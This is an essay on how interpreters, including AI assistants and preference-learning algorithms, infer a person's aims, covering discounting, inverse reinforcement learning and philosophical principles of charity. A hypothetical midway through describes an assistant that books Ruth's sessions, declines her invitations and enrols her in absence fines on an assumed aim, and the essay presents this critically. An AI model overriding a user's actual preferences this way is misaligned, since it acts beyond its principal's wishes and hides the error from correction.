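# Over-charitable interpretation: when a principal's actual aims are replaced with idealized ones

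## How a generous reading of someone's aims can replace them

Over-charitable interpretation is a mistake in working out what somebody wants. The *principal* is the person on whose behalf work is done, and the *interpreter* is the person, algorithm or AI assistant that works out the principal's aims. Presuming that the principal is reasonable is usually right, but an interpreter who holds to that presumption too firmly replaces the principal's actual aims with those of a more reasonable person, and so overlooks odd tastes, weaknesses and half-formed wishes. The mistake does the most harm when someone acts on the interpretation, as when a solicitor drafts a will from a client's rambling letter or an AI assistant does an afternoon of work based on a one-line instruction.

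Every interpreter has to presume that the other person is at least somewhat rational, because nobody observes another person's values directly, as Steinhardt and Evans stress in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue what people want. Suppose a man walks to the kitchen at midnight and opens the fridge. He is presumably hungry, but that follows only if he believes there is food in the fridge and tends to do things that get him what he wants. Without those two assumptions, his walk fits any aim, including a wish to go hungry. *Charity* is the presumption, made in order to understand someone, that the person is largely rational. Philosophers disagree about how much of it understanding requires. Anyone who has to act on an interpretation faces a further difficulty, because charity about a person's aims and charity about how the person pursues them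 can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Aims, beliefs and a planner

Researchers who build interpreters usually model a person in separate parts. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models someone as a combination of utilities, beliefs that may be false, and a way of planning that may be poor. The utilities form a *reward function* (or utility function), which assigns each outcome a number for how much the person values it. The beliefs are probabilities. An option's *expected utility* is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-four chance of something worth 8 counts for 2. The textbook rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility.

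The *planner* is the process, sound or flawed, that turns a person's aims into actions. A person has a *bias* when their choices systematically depart from what would best serve their own aims. A bias is therefore a feature of the planner, and to identify one, an interpreter needs some independent idea of what the person's aims are.

Many of the biases that matter here concern time. Most people discount rewards, giving them less weight the longer they have to wait. An exponential discounter weights a reward *t* steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so each step of delay shrinks the reward by the same proportion. *Hyperbolic discounting* uses the weight 1/(1+kt), where a larger *k* means more impatience. This curve drops steeply at first and then flattens out, which makes preferences reverse as a reward comes near. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a hyperbolic discounter takes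 $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. With *k* = 1 and time measured in days, tomorrow's $110 has a discounted value of 55, compared with 100 for the immediate $100. From a month away, the $110 is worth about 3.4 and the $100 about 3.2, so the person prefers to wait, but then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

Money makes the arithmetic easy but is a poor test of impatience. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, point out that discounting applies to when people enjoy or suffer things, and that someone who can borrow or save should take the payment that adds most to their wealth, however impatient they are. They also think the hyperbola is needlessly elaborate. In the version most economists use, everything later than the present is multiplied by the same factor β, which is below 1, on top of ordinary exponential discounting.

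*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the machine-learning version of interpreting someone's aims. It infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumed planner. As Skalse and Abate (2025) explain in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, a behavioural model specifies which behaviour each reward function would produce, and the algorithm works backwards from the behaviour to the rewards. The behavioural model plays the role that charity plays in conversation. It usually assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often and err only at random. Evans and colleagues object that human errors are often far from random, as when someone smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm that treats the smoking as good planning plus noise may predict the next cigarette very well but still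 be wrong about what the smoker values.

### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate give a small example of how this can go wrong. A person, here called Dana, can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying, Dana can exercise or go home. If Dana exercises, Dana enjoys the benefits at the next step. Buying is worth −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. Dana discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1, so the weights on successive steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

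At the front desk, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. Once Dana has paid the fee and is inside, the effort is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is better.

| Path | Value at the front desk | Value once inside |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | no longer available |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
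| Buy, exercise, enjoy | 1 | −1 |

The gym is the same in both columns, and Dana has learned nothing new. An exponential discounter with the same rewards would never have this problem, because the full plan is worth starting only if γ is above roughly 0.59, and exercise is worth doing once inside whenever γ is above roughly 0.53. Anyone patient enough to buy is therefore patient enough to finish. Exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals in general.

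Skalse and Abate define three ways a planner can handle this conflict, and Dana's next step depends on which one applies. A *resolute* agent maximises value as calculated at the start, whatever its later preferences. A resolute Dana buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* agent makes the best plan from wherever it stands, without noticing that it may abandon the plan later. A naive Dana buys the membership, meaning to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts its own later choices and picks the best action given them. A sophisticated Dana foresees going to the gym and then leaving without exercising, compares the −1 from that outcome with the 0 from not buying, and doesn't buy the membership.

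Real gym-goers seem to fall somewhere between naive and sophisticated. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in which 1,248 members of a fitness facility in the American Midwest forecast their visits over four weeks. Members overestimated their attendance on average. In the researchers' fitted model, members multiplied all future benefits by 0.55 but expected their future selves to multiply them by 0.84, which means they anticipated about a third of their own impatience.

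Suppose an interpreter gives Dana the benefit of the doubt by asking what a rational person with these rewards would do. Such a person wouldn't take the naive path, which loses 1 and gains nothing. But the resolute agent, who works out, and the sophisticated agent, who stays away from the gym, could both be called rational. Philosophers have not settled the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports that Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen all hold that rationality at least sometimes requires keeping to a plan against one's current preferences, while Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resoluteness deserves such a central place.

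Economists have the same trouble when they try to say which outcome is best for such a person. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that the field has no agreed criterion. They favour the long-run view, which drops the extra weight on the present. By that standard Dana should exercise, because the full plan is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 without any discounting. An older proposal counts one outcome as better only if the person considers it at least as good at every moment. That rule does not rank exercising against going home after the purchase, because Dana's preference changes between the desk and the changing room. The long-run view seems more useful, but an interpreter who adopts it has still chosen, on Dana's behalf, which of Dana's conflicting preferences to follow.

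### Two readings of the same evening

Suppose an AI assistant handles Dana's bills and calendar. It has a record that Dana bought a membership and went home. The renewal date is approaching.

One interpreter assumes that Dana plans soundly. A sound planner who bought the membership and went home must have liked that at least as well as going straight home, so owning the membership must be worth at least 0 in itself. And since this planner left without exercising, the effort must outweigh the benefits. The interpreter concludes that Dana enjoys being a member and doesn't care much about fitness. Both conclusions follow from the assumption, but both are wrong about Dana, for whom the membership itself is worth −1 and the benefits of exercise are the only reason to buy it. This is a *bias read as a preference*, the error of assuming sound planning and so concluding that the person wanted whatever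 the bias produced. An assistant that makes this error renews the membership, perhaps upgrades it to cover more branches, and fills the free evenings with something other than exercise, so Dana keeps paying and never gets the benefit of 30 from exercising.

Steinhardt and Evans give a trivial example of this, in which a person keeps forgetting their passwords and an algorithm monitoring their keyboard infers that they want to reset them. Recommendation systems are a more serious example. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) explains that a system that maximises the time people spend on it serves them well if that time is proportional to the benefit they get from it. When people's preferences are inconsistent, the time they spend may not reflect their true interests, and the system gives them more of what they couldn't resist.

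Another interpreter assumes that people have sensible aims, such as being healthy, and that they buy gym memberships because they intend to exercise. This interpreter concludes that Dana wants to exercise and that leaving was a lapse, which is right for Dana. But suppose another member, Ruth, likes belonging to the club, so that the membership itself is worth 2 to her. Exercise is worth −16 to her, as it is to Dana, but she cares less about the benefits, which come to 10. At the front desk, buying and going home is worth 2 to her, while buying and exercising is worth 2 − 8 + 3.3, or about −2.7. Ruth therefore buys and goes home whether she is resolute, naive or sophisticated. Her record is the same as Dana's, but she has made no mistake.

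Treating Ruth as Dana is the opposite error, a *preference read as a bias*. The interpreter assumes sensible aims and so dismisses a real but odd preference as a mistake. The assistant now books sessions at seven in the morning, declines an invitation to drinks the evening before, and signs Ruth up to a scheme that fines her for absence. If the pressure works, each visit is worth −16 + 5 = −11 to her at the moment she starts, compared with 0 for going home to rest. This error is also hard for the interpreter to notice, because each session Ruth skips looks like further proof of weak will, and any complaint she makes can be put down to temptation. The assumption of sound planning is hard to correct for a similar reason, since every renewal Dana forgets to cancel seems to confirm a love of membership. More months of the same records would not help either interpreter, and theorists have proved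 theorems about this limit.

Data from real gyms make Dana a better guess than Ruth for the average member, but they do not remove the ambiguity. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a flat monthly fee of over $70 went an average of 4.3 times a month, so they paid more than $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Members predicted 9.5 visits a month and made 4.17. Someone who saw only the contracts and assumed that members forecast correctly would have estimated attendance at two or more visits a week. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is overconfidence, either about future self-control or about how easily members will fit the gym in, and the gap between forecast and attendance strongly supports this. But they also list other possible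 explanations. Some are tastes, such as a dislike of paying per visit or a liking for other benefits of membership, and others include forgetting to cancel and a pushy salesman.

Carrera and colleagues tested whether people reveal their real aims when they commit themselves in advance. They offered gym members a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 payable only if they came often enough. The conditional offer makes sense for someone who wants to exercise and distrusts their own willpower, and 64 per cent took it when the threshold was eight visits in four weeks. But between 27 and 34 per cent accepted contracts that paid only if they came *less* often than a threshold, and about half of the people who committed to going more also committed to going less. Many had apparently misjudged the value of the offer. A signed commitment to exercise is some evidence of a wish to exercise, but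 an assistant that enforced it as the principal's real will would be relying on weaker evidence than it seems.

Experts are also tempted to diagnose bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who did much to establish present bias in economics, warn their colleagues against using it to explain why some people smoke more than others. They think the far more likely causes are differences in how much people like cigarettes, in prices, and in the peer pressure people faced when young.

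### Readings that credit higher aims

Developers are now deliberately building interpreters that lean towards sensible aims. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) presents Tempo, an assistant that infers a person's long-term strivings from everyday computer use. In one case, one of the paper's authors had been looking at a family safety monitoring service. A simpler system without the inferred strivings suggested comparing products or bookmarking the features for later. Tempo suggested setting aside half an hour before the next assignment to finish the evaluation, then sending the author's parents a short update. That may have been exactly the right suggestion, and it was easy to decline. But Tempo supplied the motive for updating the parents, and an assistant with permission to send messages could have acted on it.

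*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model according to people's choices between pairs of answers. In the paper's method, another language model estimates how likely each choice was to result from a cognitive bias, and suspect choices get less weight. The paper's stated premise is that people hold true preferences, which bias may obscure. In tests with simulated annotators who mostly favoured biased answers, the method produced models that chose the unbiased answer more often. But the test questions come with an option that counts as unbiased. One asks whether a woman named Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement, and since the second group is part of the first, there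 is a correct answer. When someone chooses between a blunt answer and a gentle one, neither choice is the correct one, so a model looking for bias would have little to go on except its own idea of sensible taste.

Benchmarks can also build in a preference for idealized aims. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces advice scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as a user who wants to avoid injury but likes extreme workouts. The instructions for generating the scenarios present the long-term goal as the user's genuine objective and give the AI agent a matching goal. This is true by stipulation in the scenarios, but an assistant that learned the pattern would also apply it to people whose actual goal is the extreme workout. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered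 Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open which preference should take priority when what people say they want conflicts with what they do. Its example is a student who keeps requesting direct answers, and who may be avoiding the work of learning or may just need the answers.

### Corrections that leave the aim alone

An interpreter can still allow for mistakes when inferring someone's aims. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An interpreter who assumes the walker knew the opening hours will infer a fondness for walks. One who allows for a false belief will infer that the walker wanted a drink, and can help by mentioning the closing time or naming another café. Similarly, if Dana books a class at the wrong branch by mistake, moving the booking serves the aim Dana already has.

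The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* draws a closely related distinction. A weak paternalist interferes with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist overrides ends he considers mistaken or irrational. A weak paternalist may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important. In John Stuart Mill's example, a person is about to step onto a damaged bridge. If there is no way to warn him, even a cautious paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage.

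Unlike paternalism, over-charitable interpretation doesn't require interference. The assistant that renews Dana's membership restricts nobody. But the two overlap when a helper claims to be correcting only the means. Making somebody wear a seatbelt is weak paternalism if that person really prefers safety to convenience. A helper who assumes that preference because sensible people have it may be overriding the person's ends while sincerely believing that only the means are at issue.

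## Deciding how much rationality to presume

The case for charity began with translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language with no dictionary. Quine thought that if the translations had people asserting absurdities, then past a certain point bad translation was a more likely explanation than silly speakers. He tied even logical words to behaviour, so that a foreign word means "not" if adding it turns a short sentence that people will assent to into one they reject. A linguist who finds people assenting both to a sentence and to its negation has therefore probably picked the wrong word for "not". Thagard and Nisbett, in *Rationality and Charity* (1983), accordingly treat Quine's principle as a rule about beliefs, so it doesn't cover what the speakers want.

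Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued that charity is unavoidable. Someone who doesn't know a language can't work out what a speaker means without knowing what the speaker believes, and can't find out what the speaker believes without understanding what the speaker says. Davidson broke this circle by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true. Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* repeats Davidson's example of Kurt, who says "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. A listener who assumes that Kurt is usually right about the weather around him can conclude, after enough showers, that the sentence means it is raining. Without that assumption, the listener couldn't rule out that Kurt means it is dry and is wrong every time. Davidson concluded that to understand others, "we must count them right in most matters".

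Davidson's argument leaves more room for error than it may seem to. He allowed for mistakes that an interpreter can explain, and he wanted his method to make disagreement intelligible, not to remove it. The argument also gives little guidance to people who already share a language. A solicitor reading a client's letter in plain English has already made all the assumptions Davidson calls compulsory, and they don't help the solicitor decide whether the client really means to leave the house to a cat sanctuary.

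Davidson extended charity to aims. He wanted the interpreter to find each speaker, by the interpreter's own standards, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, explains that this combines two requirements, coherence and correspondence. Coherence means that a person's attitudes fit together, so that they pursue their desires in ways that make sense given their beliefs. Correspondence means that the person responds to the world much as the interpreter would, and so forms broadly similar beliefs and desires. Coherence allows almost any aims. Only correspondence makes them resemble the interpreter's, and Lillehammer argues that it does so only for a core of basic values, so one person can want ice cream and another pickled eels. Even someone who collects saucers of mud, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a desire that seems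 to make no sense, would not obviously fail Davidson's test if the rest of their attitudes fit together. So an interpreter can't cite Davidson as grounds for rejecting a single odd wish.

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as rational. The observer ascribes the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, its needs for information and its history. Thagard and Nisbett quote him as defining rationality as "optimal design relative to a goal", so the goal has to be specified separately. A father who plays chess badly so that his daughter can win is playing very well relative to his goal, but an observer who assumes he wants to win will keep mispredicting his moves. Dennett also filled in desires by asking what a creature in that position ought to want. That seems a reasonable way to start with a frog, but it is riskier with someone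 like the father, whose actual goal may differ from the one an observer would expect.

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined having to work out the mind of a man called Karl from a complete physical record of him. For beliefs, charity means crediting Karl with what the interpreter's own way of learning would have produced from Karl's evidence, including the mistakes. For desires, it means crediting him with what the interpreter's own basic values would lead to, given Karl's beliefs. A further principle, which Lewis gave another name, is that Karl's actions should maximise expected utility given those beliefs and desires. An interpreter can therefore presume sound beliefs, sensible aims and sound planning separately, and an argument for one does not support the others. Lewis warned against applying charity too strictly to either beliefs or desires, because Karl's training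 may have changed both how he learns and what he basically values. He may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or he may have learned to like raw eel.

### Five strengths of charity

Paul Thagard, a philosopher, and Richard Nisbett, a psychologist, asked how strictly anyone should follow such principles. They call conduct rational when it meets the best standards currently available, and they distinguish five levels:

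1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't give the interpretation that they are irrational any head start over others.
3. Don't judge people irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing instead of following the standard.
4. Judge people irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never judge people irrational.

Each level can apply in three domains. In translation, the interpreter avoids making people's words contradictory or absurd. In inference, the interpreter avoids reading their reasoning as violating logic or statistics. In choice, the interpreter avoids reading their decisions as violating the standards for deciding well. That makes fifteen principles, and an interpreter can be strict in one domain and relaxed in another without contradiction.

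Thagard and Nisbett defend level 3. They think levels 1 and 2 are too weak to help, because judging someone irrational is serious and an interpreter should have more to go on than an open mind. At level 3, the interpreter must show that the person's answer was wrong, explain what the person was doing, and have evidence that people do it. In one of their examples, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about the proportion of boys among babies born at two hospitals, one with 15 births a day and the other with 45. A day with a lopsided proportion is more likely at the smaller hospital, but people tended to think it equally likely at both. The explanation of the error is that they ignore sample size.

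### One purchase at two strengths

Suppose Owen is buying a kettle online. One model has four reviews, all favourable. Another costs the same and has 3,000 reviews, 94 per cent of them favourable. Owen buys the one with four reviews.

A perfect score from four reviewers is weak evidence. If a kettle pleases only 80 per cent of its buyers, four randomly chosen reviewers will all like it about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). The chance that it would please 94 per cent of 3,000 reviewers is practically zero.

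An interpreter at level 5 has to assume that Owen knows this, and so must conclude that he wanted something other than the kettle most likely to please him. Perhaps he likes to support small manufacturers, enjoys a gamble, or wants a kettle that none of his friends own. An interpreter at level 3 can conclude that Owen wanted a good kettle and gave four reviews as much weight as three thousand, which is the mistake people made about the hospitals. If Owen then asks an assistant to order a toaster, an assistant using the level 5 reading would choose an obscure brand, while one using the level 3 reading would choose a well-tested brand or point out that four reviews aren't many. Level 4 would give the same result as level 5 here, because one kettle isn't overwhelming evidence.

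At level 3, the interpreter can diagnose a mistake, but the diagnosis may still be wrong. The hospital study is evidence about people in general. If Owen chose small manufacturers in earlier orders even when their rivals had just as many reviews and better ones, those orders are evidence that he does like small manufacturers, and the interpreter should accept that he does.

### Arguments against the stronger levels

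Thagard and Nisbett draw some of their arguments from anthropology. Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and anthropologist, warned that an overcharitable interpreter, determined to clear a culture's concepts of incoherence, is "bound to misdescribe the social situation". His example was the *agurram*, a status among the Berbers of central Morocco. The surrounding tribesmen who use the holders' services select them, though people there generally believe that God does. The institution depends both on this belief and on its being false, so a translator who made the concept coherent could not explain how the institution works. Requests can be contradictory in the same way. If a manager wants a public consultation on a decision already taken, an assistant who charitably assumes that the decision is still open will write the wrong notice.

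Their other anthropological case is weaker. The Nuer of East Africa reportedly say that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light, which Thagard and Nisbett take as a breach of the logic of identity. But someone can say that whales are mammals and deny that mammals are whales without contradicting themselves, and "is" might work that way here. Thagard and Nisbett expect replies of this kind and turn to Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He meant to challenge the principle of contradiction, so a translation without the contradiction would lose his point.

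The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that it is simpler to suppose that people have sound reasoning mechanisms, which distraction and other interference sometimes upset. Thagard and Nisbett answer that this explanation stops being simple when people make the same mistakes regularly, because the interpreter has to invent a new interference for each one. They also point out that people can't learn from errors that nobody acknowledges. For example, if an assistant assumes Owen just likes obscure kettles, it has no reason to tell him about sample sizes.

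They add, following the psychologist Robyn Dawes, that if everyone reasons soundly, people who cause harm must have meant to, or at least have put their own interests first. Being generous about someone's reasoning can therefore lead to a much harsher view of their aims. For example, an accountant who assumes that a colleague can't have made an arithmetic error in an expenses claim will start to suspect theft.

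In experiments on choice, people often bet badly. Thagard and Nisbett describe critics who reply that the bettors were maximising amusement or self-esteem rather than money. They accept that this may be true but deny that anyone has to take it seriously without independent evidence. Such evidence is easy to imagine, since people who bet for amusement should sometimes be willing to play for nothing or pay for another round.

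Thagard and Nisbett concede that charity is more defensible for choice than for inference. An interpreter can often check an inference by looking at its rules and information. But many beliefs and desires lie behind any action, and one that nobody has noticed might justify it. Because no one can rule out every such possibility, the presumption of rationality is extraordinarily hard to overturn. Thagard and Nisbett were also more tentative about calling decision-makers irrational, partly because psychologists in 1983 were still working out what people do when they depart from the standard theory, and partly because the theory itself might need revising.

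The possibility that someone had a reason for a choice is grounds to hesitate before calling it irrational, but it isn't evidence of any particular hidden desire. A love of amusement would explain a good bet as well as a bad one, so the bad bet is hardly evidence for it. An interpreter who moves from "Owen may have had a reason" to "Owen likes small manufacturers" has treated a bias as a preference while appearing modest.

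Lewiński thinks that critics such as Thagard and Nisbett blame Davidson for stricter principles that other people derived from his. On Lewiński's account, Davidson's charity makes it possible to detect errors, because a belief can stand out as mistaken only against many that are not. Thagard and Nisbett call Davidson's principle astoundingly strong, but their view seems closer to his than that suggests. Davidson allows for errors that can be explained, and they require an interpreter who finds an error to explain it, so the two views would often permit the same judgments.

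### Putting oneself in the other person's place

In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy proposed replacing charity with a principle of humanity. Lander University's *The Principle of Charity*, a teaching page, gives it in Dennett's words: the interpreter should ascribe the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". These attitudes must be intelligible, but they need not be correct. This makes familiar errors easy to ascribe, since most people can imagine being impressed by four glowing reviews, or walking to a café without checking whether it is open. Thagard and Nisbett quote with approval a similar observation by the philosopher Stephen Stich, that people readily describe others as believing and wanting things as long as they can imagine making the same errors themselves.

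Unfamiliar people are harder to interpret because we have to decide how much of the other person belongs to the "circumstances". Suppose a man who has never cared for music is choosing a birthday present for his sister, who plays the viola. If he imagines only having her flat and her income, he will conclude that she needs a better sofa. If he also imagines having her love of the viola, he will choose well, but the principle didn't help him find out about the viola in the first place. Lewis's raw eel example raises the same problem.

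An example on Lander University's page, meant to show the benefits of the principle, also shows this risk. Some Hindus worship God as a child, in the form of Krishna. The page suggests that a Christian who finds this strange can make sense of it by thinking of the Christ Child. But it also quotes the Hindu monk Swami Vivekananda, who says the practice is meant to detach all ideas of power from God. A Christian who stops at the resemblance could easily miss that purpose. The comparison is useful as a first guess, provided that the interpreter then asks what the worshipper is trying to do.

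Stevens, in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, calls this failing *egocentric charity*. It means looking for a reading that makes someone's argument strong from the interpreter's own point of view, which may produce a good argument that its supposed author wouldn't recognise. The philosopher Trudy Govier, who developed this worry in the 1980s, feared that charity would erase the other person's otherness. *Emic charity* means asking how the argument looks strong from the speaker's point of view, given their experience and commitments. Stevens thinks this isn't enough by itself either, because the interpreter can end up treating the speaker as an object of study and never consider adopting their reasons. She recommends doing both in sequence, usually starting with emic charity, so that what the interpreter learns about the speaker limits any later improvements to the argument.

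### When one person has power over another

*Interpretation under Oppression* examines charity as a moral rule, the everyday advice to think the best of people. Flowerree objects that people who follow this rule focus on the person being interpreted and neglect everyone else. When a church gives a pastor accused of abuse the benefit of the doubt, it harms the accuser and may harm later victims. Accusers also suffer far more for accusing a powerful insider than for accusing someone of low status. Flowerree therefore predicts that calls for charity will mostly protect powerful members of a group. Lewiński's paradox of charity adds to the problem, since interpreting one side of any dispute more kindly tends to make the other look worse.

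Even a reading that seems kind to the weaker person can dismiss what that person said. Flowerree's example is Christine Blasey Ford, who testified that Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court, had sexually assaulted her when they were at school. Some people responded that they believed she believed it. This response treats her as sincere and of sound mind but rejects the claim she came to make. Flowerree points out that the alternatives also do harm. People who seem ignorant lose their standing as sources of information, and people who seem irrational may have decisions made for them.

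Lockard (2023), in *The Charitability Gap*, argues that academic philosophers demand charity disproportionately from colleagues who are already marginalised. She is particularly concerned with calls for charity towards racist or sexist texts, but she hesitates to give up charity altogether. According to Stevens, Lockard also argues that mainstream interpreters often recast minority speakers' views as closer to mainstream ones, which spares the majority a challenge.

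Flowerree relies on cases and a prediction, without counts of how often interpreters make this mistake. But one part of the argument applies well beyond churches and courts. Equals correct each other's misreadings, while a powerful interpreter who gets someone wrong may never hear about it. Suppose a care-home manager charitably attributes a resident's refusal to join the singing to tiredness. If the resident actually dislikes the singing, or the manager, she may find it easier to agree that she is tired, and the manager will take her agreement as confirmation.

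Flowerree would replace the principle of charity with an "Aim of Justice", which is to interpret people in a way that tracks all the morally relevant features of the situation. Flowerree presents this as a sketch and doesn't explain how to rank those features when they conflict. Flowerree also gives advice that is easier to use, which is that interpreters in a dominant position should read first-hand accounts by people in the other position and take up that perspective fully before trying to reconcile it with their own.

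### Choosing a strength

A workable rule sets the strength of the presumption separately for words, reasoning and aims. For words, level 4 suits an interpreter who barely knows the language, the jargon or the person, because anything that seems absurd is then most likely a misreading. Thagard and Nisbett's argument against level 4 in translation assumes that the translator already knows the language well, and an interpreter who does should drop to level 3.

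Level 3 is the right default for reasoning. The interpreter may attribute a mistake to someone after identifying the mistake and finding evidence that this person or others in a similar position make it.

To identify a person's aims, the interpreter should begin with what the person has said and done. A desire the person has never expressed, like a hidden mistake, needs some evidence apart from the choice it is supposed to explain. This applies to a taste for obscure kettles, and equally to a wish for health or self-improvement that the interpreter assumes because sensible people have one. Stevens's order is useful here with a different last step. With an argument, the interpreter ends by asking whether the speaker's reason is a good one. A principal's aim doesn't have to persuade the interpreter, so the last step should be to check the person's facts and methods.

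When there is no evidence of either a mistake or a hidden desire, the interpreter should choose an action that works in both cases, or ask. Owen's assistant could show him two toasters with the number of reviews beside each rating, and ask whether he minds who makes them. If the person would find it hard to object, as the care-home resident does, the interpreter should require more evidence before acting on any reading, and should ask in a way that makes the unwelcome answer easy to give.

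## Inferring preferences from a person who is tempted or misinformed

A preference-learning algorithm can attribute a choice to a mistake only if its model of the person includes that kind of mistake. Many models include only random slips, so the algorithm treats every other kind of mistake as a preference. Other models also include temptation and false belief, so the algorithm can infer whether a person wanted what they chose, gave in to temptation, or had the facts wrong. This works well in small examples, but the result depends heavily on which mistakes the designers include and how common they assume them to be.

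### Random slips and steady errors

In the usual model of noisy rationality, the probability that a person chooses an action is proportional to e^(α × expected utility), where α measures how reliably they pick the better option. If α is 0, the person chooses at random. If two options differ by 1 in expected utility, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when α is 1, and 95 per cent of the time when α is 3. The formula suits slips such as pressing the wrong button in a lift. These slips don't consistently favour any one option, so they cancel out over many choices, and the person picks their favourite option most often.

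Suppose a smoker wants to quit but smokes on nine evenings out of ten, so the odds of her smoking are 9 to 1. Under the formula, the natural logarithm of those odds, about 2.2, equals α times the difference in utility between smoking and abstaining. If α is 1, smoking is worth 2.2 more to her than abstaining, and if α is 10, it is worth 0.22 more. No positive α makes abstaining the better option. Observing her for another year would only make the interpreter more confident that she prefers smoking, because her errors are always in favor of smoking.

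Observing the person's behaviour in other circumstances may not help either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a long-term smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or assumes he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across many such situations, but they still expect a good assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. People reach that judgment through their experience of addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that it is easy to state as a formal assumption.

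Errors about facts can be just as one-sided. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, so the student probably wanted to finish earlier. An algorithm that assumes errors are random cannot favor that explanation over the opposite one, that the student overestimated the time needed and wanted to finish even later.

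Steinhardt and Evans also simulated procrastination. A person has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last day. The work is tedious, with a disutility of 1, and an algorithm has to estimate how much she values having the paper done. A perfect planner would do the work on day one or never, so after six days an algorithm that assumes good planning plus noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finally writes it, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the algorithm now attributes the whole sequence to heavy noise. An algorithm that also considers hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care. On day six, an assistant using the noise-only estimate might take the paper off her to-do list, while one using the other estimate might remind her about it.

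### Inferring beliefs, biases and preferences together

The method that Evans and colleagues published in 2016 makes room for such mistakes by treating the whole person as unknown, and not only the person's utilities. It works as follows:

1. Describe a possible person by five items: beliefs about the world, utilities, type, discount rate *k*, and noise α. The type records whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether naively or with accurate foresight.
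2. Calculate how likely that person would be to do what the real person did. The calculation uses the noisy-rationality formula, but with each future utility multiplied by 1/(1+kd), where *d* is the delay, and with probabilities taken from what the person believes.
3. Give each possible person a prior, a probability before seeing any behaviour. Evans and colleagues spread the prior evenly over a limited range for each item.
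4. Apply Bayes' rule, which multiplies each possible person's prior by the likelihood from step 2 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
5. To answer a particular question, such as whether the person prefers the café, add up the probabilities of all the possible people who do.

Evans and colleagues wrote each possible person as a short computer program. The program for a naive person predicts its next choice by still counting delays from the present. The program for a sophisticated person resets the delay to zero at that choice, which correctly predicts how the person will see it when the time comes. A researcher can add another bias by changing a few lines, and general-purpose software then infers the person's preferences.

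Their examples are set in a small town laid out as a grid. Alice skips the nearer of two branches of a donut shop and takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian café, but she stops to eat at the other donut branch on the way. Someone who wanted donuts and planned well would have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. The method therefore yields two possible explanations, either that Alice's choices are very noisy or that she is naive and gave in to temptation.

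If she is naive, her route implies that she values the café more than a donut, but not by enough to resist one at the door. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *k* is 1, a donut is worth 6 to her and a café meal is worth *V*. At the start, the nearer branch is 3 steps away and the café is 6, so the donut has a discounted value of 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal *V*/7. She sets off for the café only if *V* is above 10.5. At the door of the other branch, the donut is worth 6 and the meal, two steps further on, is worth *V*/3, so she gives in only if *V* is below 18.

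Another walker, Beth, does reach the café, but by a longer route that avoids the donut branch. A sophisticated planner who likes the café and knows her own weakness would do this. The explanation works best when her liking for the café balances her discount rate. If she liked the café far more than she discounted the future, she could safely take the short route, and if she liked it very little, she would go straight for a donut.

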